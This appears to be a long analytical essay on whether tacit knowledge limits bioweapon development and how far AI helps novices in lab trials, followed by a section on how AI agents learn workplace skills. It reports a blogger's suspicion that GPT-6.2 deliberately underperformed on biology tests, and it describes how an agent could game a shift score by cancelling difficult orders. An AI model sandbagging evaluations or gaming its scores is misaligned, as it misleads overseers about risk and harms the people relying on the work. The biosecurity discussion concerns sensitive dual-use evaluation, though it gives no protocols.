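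Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes know-how that no individual has. A team that has worked together for years holds *communal* knowledge, which tends to disappear if the team splits up. An organisation's habits, such as how it divides work and whether people talk about failures, also affect whether its members learn. Secret programmes struggle to build know-how because most start with little relevant expertise, and the measures they take to avoid detection get in the way of learning.

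Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s. According to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for Steve Newman's publication Second Thoughts, the cult had an estimated $1 billion, and its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. It had made mistakes at several stages because, Olvera argues, its specialists had no experience of those particular stages, even if they had a degree in microbiology.

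A commenter who has worked with DNA objected that Aum was freakishly incompetent and that another group might not be. That is a reasonable worry about relying on one cult. Aum's failure in biology also didn't prevent it from committing mass murder, since it killed people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### The case that the barrier is low

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), argues that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey list what makes a technical project succeed, drawing on past efforts to document work with viruses and on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that language models can put the items on this list into words. They also questioned three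 models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a virology task that they treat as a test case for other viruses. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case refutes the strong claim that a lone person can't do demanding practical chemistry without a teacher. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, since those who tried and gave up seldom become case studies. It may also be a poor guide to biology, because Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually doesn't matter in chemistry, while in biology a stray organism multiplies.

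Brent and McKelvey conclude more from the conversations with the models than the conversations establish. A conversation can show that the advice is correct, but the dispute is about whether a beginner can carry out correct advice. Most of the people in Collins's study also had correct advice. Trials in which beginners do laboratory work with and without AI test this more directly.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, take a different approach. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in an article of October 2026 that draws on about sixty years of laboratory experience among its scientists. They complain that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, so that the hard skills make the easy ones look hard too. They sort the skills by how long people take to learn them:

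- basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without;
- carrying out a whole protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does recognising common failures;
- adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions takes months to years;
- diagnosing failures that no document covers takes years.

They accept that the skills at the end of this list are real barriers for a beginner, but claim that the simplest path to misuse needs only the skills at the start. To show that those early skills are within reach, they point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students enter an international synthetic biology competition each year.

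These numbers show that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory work, but most of the people counted had teachers and a working laboratory, and someone hiding their purpose might have neither. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest path, which is awkward to debate in public because a full defence of it would describe the path, so outsiders mostly have to decide how far to trust the people making it.

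### Whether the two sides mean the same thing

The two sides largely mean different things by "tacit knowledge", and each has a fair criticism of how the other uses the term. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people who expect AI to overcome the barrier reduce tacit knowledge to tips that somebody could write down, which in Collins's terms means treating it all as relational. Jia and colleagues say that people who expect the barrier to hold apply the term too broadly, including skills that a student picks up in a few weeks.

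Even the meaning of "communal" knowledge differs between them. For Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a team's knowledge exceeds the sum of what its members know, and no single member has all of it. In the classification Jia and colleagues use, communal knowledge can still, in principle, consist of unspoken judgement and physical skill, which individuals can learn. Collins's collective knowledge concerns a community's sense of what counts as right, which may matter very little to somebody who only wants to cause harm.

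Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and the SecureBio article also address different products. She insists that a biological agent isn't a weapon, and she includes every later stage up to delivery. The article is about whether non-experts can complete laboratory protocols for producing pathogens. Both could be right, because a beginner might manage the laboratory work but not the later stages, or might not need a weapon that an army could store and use.

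The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much protocols must be adapted to new sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that a protocol always needs changes, because the water, equipment and people differ. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to make such changes takes months to years, so if she is right, their own estimates imply a serious barrier. They answer that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. Who is right probably depends on the protocol, so any general claim about "the tacit-knowledge barrier", including the claim that it is a myth, is suspect.

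It is also unclear whether a beginner can tell good advice from bad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that a non-expert wouldn't spot. How much this matters depends on how soon the work exposes the error. Collins says a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so its builder knew at once whether the last change had helped. With that kind of signal, even a mediocre adviser is useful, because the learner can try each suggestion and drop the bad ones. The learner can't do this if a mistake made in the second week shows up only in the tenth, or only when someone uses the product.

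Olvera takes a position between the two camps. She thinks tacit knowledge is a real barrier today for someone without a mentor, but that none of the difficulties is permanent because automated laboratories will take over more of the skilled work. She also observes that most tests of AI models measure textbook knowledge, so they would not detect AI beginning to supply practical knowledge.

### What past failures can show

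Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history is good evidence about what went wrong, but weaker evidence about what success requires. The Manhattan Project shows that experience with a weapon is not necessary to build one. As Dennis notes, its designers had no tacit knowledge of building atomic bombs, because nobody had built one. They had deep experience in neighbouring fields, from experimental physics to amateur radio, and enough money and time to learn the rest by trying. They needed to be able to learn from failed attempts, which is usually possible for a wealthy state but often not for a small group in hiding.

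The number of cases is also small. Suppose historians could identify ten serious attempts by small groups at some kind of attack, all of them failures, and suppose each had the same chance $p$ of success. The probability of ten failures is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% until

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

Ten failures in ten attempts would thus be compatible, at the usual standard of evidence, with a success rate of one in four. The figure of ten is hypothetical, but the actual number of well-documented attempts isn't large, and those attempts weren't very similar.

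None of the groups in this history had an adviser that could look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest a cause, so their failures are evidence of how hard the work was without one. Such an adviser could improve the odds of success a good deal if the groups mostly lacked relational tacit knowledge, but much less if they mostly lacked manual skill or time for experiments. The historical accounts seldom separate these causes.

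## Trials of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work

The most direct test of whether AI can make up for missing experience is to give half of a group of beginners AI, have them all do laboratory work, and count how many succeed. Few researchers have done this. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a pilot in which ten people who had never worked in a biology laboratory did a basic exercise with harmless bacteria. The pilot compared using an AI model with using the internet alone.

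Researchers can use a pilot like this to learn how to run a bigger study, but it is far too small to measure uplift. Suppose four of five people with AI succeed, compared with one of five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block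 dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of.

There were 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the RNA in a sample. The middle three tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main result would be the number of participants who completed all three.

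Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked, but couldn't ask anybody for help. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Active Site supplied the room, equipment, materials and wages, so the trial did not test buying materials or setting up a laboratory. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to use the product of one in the next, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual.

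### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by two and a half. In absolute terms, a gain of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely, on a standard calculation from the same counts. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed a gain of about 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, which would have meant roughly 14 successes without AI and 31 with it. The results make a gain that large very unlikely, but they don't exclude the assumed ratio of a little over two.

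So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only about 36% of the time, and a tripling of the odds about 73% of the time.

The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Four participants in one group and five in the other succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly. They had therefore completed all three core tasks, because only participants who had managed the cell culture could try to produce the virus. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at DNA assembly, about two people in each group would have managed both. Some participants were evidently good at all three tasks, and the main result depends heavily on which group they happened to be in.

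The individual tasks have more successes to compare. The percentages in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, correspond to these head counts:

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 |
| DNA assembly | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 |
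| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 in the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 in the control group, and this difference was significant. This is decent evidence that AI helped somewhat with cell culture, but Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would be significant by chance.

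The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already done the first four, so an early lead tends to persist.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It put the uplift on a typical single task at 1.42, which means that if 10 people in 100 can do a task without AI, about 14 can do it with AI. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, with about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. For completing all three tasks, the outcome covered by the earlier interval, the same model gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than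 a planned one, but it still probably gives the best single estimate from the trial.

These results only partly fit the usual account of tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, as one would expect if beginners mostly needed to see how the work is done. But over half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor because it relies on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than 80% of both groups failed at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right pieces beforehand.

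### Bad plans or unpractised hands

Before assembling DNA in the trial, participants had to choose which pieces to join and how to join them. Someone with the right knowledge can make these choices at a desk. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks to see who chose correctly.

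Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and 12 succeeded. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right combination with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have succeeded. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 as requesting the correct materials, which made nearly all the failures seem to have happened at the bench, but many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces.

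So the same 12 successes are 20% of the people who requested materials, but 41% of the people who had a workable plan:

$$\frac{12}{60} = \frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} \approx 0.48 \times 0.41.$$

Planning and bench work held this group back by about the same amount. The success rate would have been about 41% with perfect plans and unchanged bench work, and about 48% with perfect bench work and unchanged plans.

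The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. They quite possibly would have failed more often than those with good plans, since somebody careful enough to choose the right pieces is probably more careful with a pipette too. The figure also comes from only 29 people, so chance alone could have made it much too high or too low.

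Even so, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial showed a tacit-knowledge barrier. About half of the participants who requested materials were following plans that couldn't have worked at any level of laboratory skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

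However, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Some of them presumably lacked manual skill, and others may have followed bad advice about the bench work, so their failure rate doesn't measure manual skill alone either. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose this subtask partly because they expected AI to be useful for it, which favours the argument that bad advice was to blame. The balance between planning and manual skill could be quite different for virus production.

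If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group, an uplift of about 1.75 on this task. The effect would have been noticeable but smaller than the one the planners assumed for the full workflow.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and give much better answers to poorly written questions. The researchers therefore think a new trial could find that AI helps beginners more. Because their finding is about the quality of the advice, a trial would still be needed to show how many beginners can carry it out.

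### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than trained experts on several sets, according to Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from two universities.

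The critical essay *Novice Uplift?* reports that novices answered 5% of questions correctly without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of these rates is 3.4, so the multiple of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the problems. The gain was about 12 percentage points, and novices with AI still got most answers wrong. But a low score can be impressive when the questions are very hard. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the question sets, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of this test, while novices with AI scored 28%.

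The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the same test with no human involved. Some of the gap between their scores and the novices' may reflect newer models, but the novices probably also missed much of the help the AI could have given them. They may have left out an important detail or abandoned a correct answer. People in the Active Site trial may have missed out on help too, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph. But using AI more doesn't seem to have been enough, because heavier users were no more successful at cell culture than lighter users.

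One reason for the difference between the two studies is that a novice at a computer can submit the model's answer as it is, while a novice in a laboratory has to understand the answer well enough to act on it and then do the physical work. But this can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the DNA pieces was also a computer task, and AI frequently got it wrong. An average over eight sets of problems does little to predict whether a model will get right a single decision that every later step depends on.

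### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some people object that these trials test the wrong group. A complete beginner is unlikely to produce a dangerous virus with or without AI. Someone with a few years of training in a related field already has manual skill and can sometimes tell when advice is wrong, and may lack only the specific knowledge that a model can supply. The microbiologists in Aum Shinrikyo fit this description much better than Active Site's undergraduates did.

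Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's suggestions and ask better follow-up questions, which could explain why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies. They found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI in the cell culture task. But they had excluded everyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so a difference between beginners and graduates could easily exist without appearing in their data.

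Novices are still worth testing because they far outnumber trained people, so even a small increase in each one's chance of success could matter. They are also easier to compare. Trained people differ so much in what they already know that a trial would need perhaps a hundred or more of them for random assignment to even out the differences. Recruiting that many microbiologists for eight weeks would be expensive, and difficult because most have jobs.

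The objection limits how far a weak result for novices can reassure us. The Active Site trial studied people who started with almost no laboratory skill, so it provides very little evidence about a graduate student who wants to move into a new area. Active Site itself names PhD students as a group to study next.

### Tests of newer models

As of late November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. Participants in the Active Site trial mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last weeks. Evaluators have tested newer models with faster methods that don't involve beginners.

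In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older tests, which use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. This is useful to measure because a beginner with a failed experiment has a blurry photograph or a strange reading and needs to know what it means. But the test starts from data already collected, so it doesn't show whether a beginner would have collected the right data or realised there was a problem to ask about.

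Deciding what to do next seems to be harder for AI than interpreting the last result. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to commit to a next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable disagreement, since the criteria come from what the laboratory actually decided. By giving the agents one-sentence hints, the researchers also found that they often had the necessary knowledge. A beginner usually couldn't give such a hint, though an experienced scientist could.

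In the most ambitious recent test, an AI model had to do simulated laboratory work on its own. OpenAI described the test, an evaluation by Sequitur Research, in the November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2, a document on the model's abilities and risks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes that description. GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work in simulation, modifying three harmless organisms and checking the results. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes, with no human guidance after the start.

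The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sequitur found large improvements, while OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. Alternatively, Sequitur's and OpenAI's tests may measure different things, and the model may have improved more at managing a long project than at answering hard questions.

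The simulation assumes a well-resourced, advanced facility, which few attackers would have. It can also include only the problems its designers thought of, so it may miss some that occur in real laboratories, such as mislabelled bottles or a freezer left open. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. For now, the evaluation is better evidence of what an agent might do with an automated laboratory than of what a beginner could do with an agent's help.

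Question-and-answer tests have a different weakness, which is that they become too easy as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing biology tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk. These gains make the lack of a newer trial more troubling, because the mid-2025 results probably understate how much current models help beginners.

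Cost only partly explains the delay. According to METR (2026), the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million cost of a leading set of biology test questions. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers release new models every few months. METR also asks how to teach novices to get the most out of a new model, and how to find the model's bad advice in hundreds of pages of conversation.

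The next trial could partly address that second problem by adding a third group that gets a correct plan written by an expert but no AI. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, improving the written advice probably wouldn't help beginners much, whichever model wrote it. If the group did far better, the weak result from 2025 would be mostly due to the quality of the advice, and newer models may already have removed much of the difficulty.

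## How AI systems learn practical skills

Developers can help a model acquire practical skills, such as giving laboratory advice, by training it on recordings of people working, paying experts to teach it, or letting it practise in a simulated workplace. After deployment, the agent can keep notes, and the model can still be updated from its experience.

A warehouse shift supervisor decides who unloads lorries, who picks orders from the shelves and who packs them, and changes the plan when a lorry is late or people call in sick. An AI agent could do much of this through the warehouse's software while people do the lifting. It would need general knowledge, such as how long a lorry takes to unload, and local knowledge, such as which dock door sticks in frost.

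An agent can keep what it has learned in two places, the model's weights $\theta$ and a store $s$ outside the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of learning from experience, writes learning as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

where $e_n$ is the latest experience and $U_n$ is the procedure that turns it into a change. Recordings, expert teaching and simulated practice mostly change $\theta$ before the agent starts work. Notes change $s$ during the work and leave $\theta$ alone. Updating the model in use changes $\theta$ during the work. Researchers apply the term *continual learning* to this, and often to note-keeping as well.

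### Recordings of people at work

The model receives part of a recording and predicts what comes next, usually the next word. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. For the warehouse, the recordings might include manuals, supervisors' complaints on forums and videos of loading bays. To predict how a story about a late lorry continues, the model has to learn something about how late lorries affect a shift. It can learn a lot of general knowledge this way, including details mentioned only in passing.

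A large training run is expensive, but adding one more job to it costs little if recordings of that work already exist. They often don't, because people write a lot about their work but seldom record every click they make. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave this shortage as one reason to expect slow progress in agents that operate ordinary software.

Recordings also show what people did, but rarely what would have happened if they had acted differently. If supervisors always put extra staff on the loading bay before a holiday, the model can learn to do the same without learning whether it helps.

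### Demonstrations and corrections from experts

Experienced supervisors can write out how they would staff a difficult shift, and training on these examples makes the model's output more like theirs. Supervisors can also correct the model's plans or choose the better of two plans. Someone who can't explain why one roster is better can still choose it, so experts can pass on some judgement they have never put into words. This includes a sense of what other people will accept, such as whether staff would think it fair to give the same person the freezer aisle three nights running.

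The main cost is the experts' time. For one job, a thousand worked shifts at two hours each and $60 an hour would cost $120,000. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes the leading models' improvement partly to billions of dollars of spending and partly to larger models and clever research.

Demonstrations mislead when the expert uses information that the model never receives. A supervisor may move two people to the loading bay because she heard a lorry reversing. The written record contains only the move, so the model may learn to move people at the wrong times. Experts also rarely make the model's mistakes, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from them. Having people correct the model's own plans helps, but they have to read every plan.

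### Practice in a simulated workplace

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt with the average for the same task. If the model ships 90%, 94%, 96% and 100% of orders on time in four runs of a simulated shift, the average is 95%. Training makes the choices in the two runs above the average more likely and those in the two runs below it less likely. The model can discover tactics that no expert demonstrated, including ways to rescue a shift it has already mismanaged.

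Building the workplace takes a lot of labour. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam*, which come with 19 imitation applications, nearly 24,000 input files and 16,125 marking criteria. The tasks are for testing, though developers could also train on them. One pass through all 120 with Claude Opus 5 cost up to $721. Training needs many attempts at each task, and a thousand passes would cost about $720,000 at the same prices, though a developer running its own model would presumably pay less. In the same December essay, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, for example to teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

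The simulation's builders tend to leave out details such as frost on dock 3. The score can also be wrong. If it counts late orders, an agent can improve it by cancelling difficult orders, and training will reinforce this just as it would reinforce good staffing. Long tasks are also harder to learn from, because a single score at the end of a ten-hour shift gives little indication of which decisions produced it.

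### Notes and memory

An agent at work can write down what it learns from the results of its actions and from complaints and corrections. On later shifts, the harness puts the relevant notes into the model's input. These notes can include facts that general training would not supply. After one frosty morning, for example, the agent could write "send the first lorry to dock 4 if it froze overnight" and use this the next day.

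Notes take little effort to write, though the model has to process them again whenever it uses them. They record facts and procedures well but are much worse at conveying how a particular team works under pressure, which a supervisor learns from hundreds of small observations. Notes can also go out of date or omit the reason for a decision. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary left out the explanation.

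### Updating the model in use

The warehouse's owner could train the model overnight on a week of the agent's plans, the corrections to them and the results, instead of writing notes. Both methods use the same experience, but changing the model's weights can capture patterns too numerous or too subtle for anyone to write down.

The owner pays for the computing, and for keeping and testing a separate version of the model. A bigger difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers demonstrated this in 1989. A model trained hard on one warehouse's rosters, for example, might get worse at answering a supplier's email. One remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. This protects the old skills, but the model can still learn the wrong lesson from a few unusual shifts.

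The owner could also combine the two methods. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), which compares learning through context with learning through weights, suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use their stored experience.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In June 2025 Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" for AI at work. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten, which he found impressive, but they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good because they noticed small details of what he and the audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences within a session but lost them when the session ended.

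Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one, who has to play from those instructions alone. No student would learn that way, however good the instructions became. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

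The saxophone is a hard case because playing it is a physical skill and the students are beginners. A model that reads notes is more like an experienced agency supervisor who arrives at an unfamiliar warehouse and finds a good handover book. That supervisor can run an adequate shift on the first day but will probably miss things the regular supervisor would catch. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for jobs like editing, where much of the value comes from knowing one client's taste, and weaker where the local knowledge fits on a few pages.

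Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job matters but disputed that reinforcement learning must be fundamentally different from how people learn. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. An AI system could do the same, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example. Both shortcomings are matters of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks that ordinary fine-tuning would probably fix Patel's podcast tasks, and that other problems, such as agents getting confused, were the main obstacle to most useful work in 2025.

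In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler blames Patel's poor results on Patel's failure to make full use of the tools. That may explain some of Patel's frustration, but not why his editors improved without better tools. The blogger thezvi, who is less sceptical than Patel, writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, "it's done". That helps with tasks that stay the same, but an editor has to keep adapting.

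A commenter who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, expected flexible learning much sooner, giving it a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The commenter reasoned that AI systems would first become superhuman programmers and then speed up the research that solves continual learning. The argument holds only if AI research can proceed without much learning on the job. Greenblatt thinks it probably can. Patel's experience gives some reason for doubt, though written notes work better for programming than for most other work.

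By December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning in 2026. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level learning was perhaps another five to ten years away. He didn't expect the first company to reach that level would dominate the field, because he thought the ability would arrive in stages.

### What tests found in 2026

Tests from 2026 support Patel's description of the problem better than they support any date for solving it. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested agents as new trainees in 50 changing workplace scenarios, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a success rate of 35%. Much stronger models have since replaced those it tested.

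*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much agents gained from experience, separately from what they could already do. The agents often read too much into their latest observations, and they also failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than systems that simply left earlier experience in the model's input. Choosing what to write down in notes seems to have hurt more than it helped.

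*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October, tested newer models. Each of its tasks is a series of five assignments in the same job. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each to reach the next. Missing any one of about 27 criteria fails an assignment. The models' weights stayed fixed, so agents could learn only through their notes and other stored material. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 28 of the 120 tasks.

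These totals don't directly measure learning. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete $0.75^5 \approx 24\%$ of the tasks, almost exactly the best system's result. That system passed 86% of first assignments and between 66% and 85% of the later ones it reached. It had more experience by then, but the assignments were also harder. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same agents with their notes wiped before each task, as *Continual Learning Exam* proposes.

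With feedback, six models averaged 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another. Memory may account for only part of this gap, because a harness also controls how the model uses its tools. Either way, an agent can get considerably better at such work without any change to the model.

### What one copy learns, all can use

When a warehouse trains a supervisor, the next one has to start from scratch. An AI system's weights and notes can be copied, so the $120,000 spent on demonstrations comes to $120 per warehouse if a thousand warehouses use the result. Patel objects that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Such rehearsal would be absurdly wasteful for one worker, who can't share it with others, but it may be cheap per copy if a million copies of an AI system use the result.

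Copies can also pool experience from the job. Suppose a refrigeration failure happens once in 500 shifts, and a person needs to deal with 20 of them to become good at it. At 230 shifts a year, that takes about 43 years, so hardly any supervisor gets there. Now suppose an agent learns so much less from each case that it needs 200. If $N$ copies each run one shift a day and share everything, the time needed is

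$$t = \frac{200 \times 500}{N}\ \text{days}.$$

With a thousand copies, this takes 100 days. The agent is ten times worse at learning from an example, but it still becomes skilled more than a hundred times sooner.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of sharing works. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studied agents that kept lessons from their work while their weights stayed fixed, and found that the lessons remained useful when passed to different models. Patel thinks that an AI able to learn on the job and combine what its copies learn might soon become superintelligent, even without further advances in algorithms.

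Private data could undo most of the advantage. If the thousand warehouses belong to 50 companies with 20 each, and no company shares its records, then $N = 20$ and the 100 days become 5,000, or nearly 14 years. Companies have good reasons to refuse, since shift records contain customers' orders and staff absences. An AI developer that serves all 50 might persuade them with a discount, or find a way to share lessons without sharing the records.

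Much of what a supervisor learns is also useless elsewhere. Other warehouses don't need to know about dock 3, and a copy of the supervisor there would do worse if it applied the lesson to its own dock 3. A person or program has to separate local facts from general ones, and the agents in Asawa and colleagues' tests often overgeneralized from a single observation.

Copies share mistakes as well. Suppose each of a thousand human supervisors has a 1% chance of badly mismanaging any given day, independently of the others. About ten warehouses have a bad day every day, and the company copes. If a thousand copies have one fault in common that appears on 1% of days, the average is still ten warehouses a day, but on three or four days a year nothing leaves any of them. (A correction also reaches every copy at once, so the same fault shouldn't last as long.)

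### How much practice a faster learner would need

Greenblatt says AI systems learn less from each example than people do, but future systems might learn more. Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If that changed, an agent might need very little practice.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research on human experts and divides expertise into recognising patterns and simulating what will happen next. In one example, a fire lieutenant sprays a kitchen fire and notices that the water has little effect and that the room is too hot and too quiet. This doesn't match the kitchen fires he knows, so he orders his crew out. Moments later, the floor collapses into a burning basement he hadn't known about. When experts don't recognise a situation,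 they simulate it in their heads, but Sotala reports that people usually manage only about three causes at a time. A computer could handle many more, though only if it had good patterns to build the simulation from.

People acquire these patterns through practice, which does little without feedback. Weather forecasters and livestock judges become skilled, but stockbrokers and parole officers often don't, even with long experience, because their feedback is poor or what they predict is too irregular. Feedback can also vary within one job. A warehouse supervisor learns the same day whether the lorries left on time, but may learn only months later, if ever, that an unfair roster drove a good worker to resign.

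Sotala argues that a learner can get much of its feedback from records. Chess players improve by studying published games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and then checking it. They spend more time on this than on playing opponents. An agent learning to run shifts could do the same with last year's shift logs, predicting the backlog at noon and then looking it up, and could go through thousands of shifts before running one. Sotala concludes that the need to interact with the world wouldn't necessarily slow an AI system's learning very much, at least in fields such as mathematics and software security.

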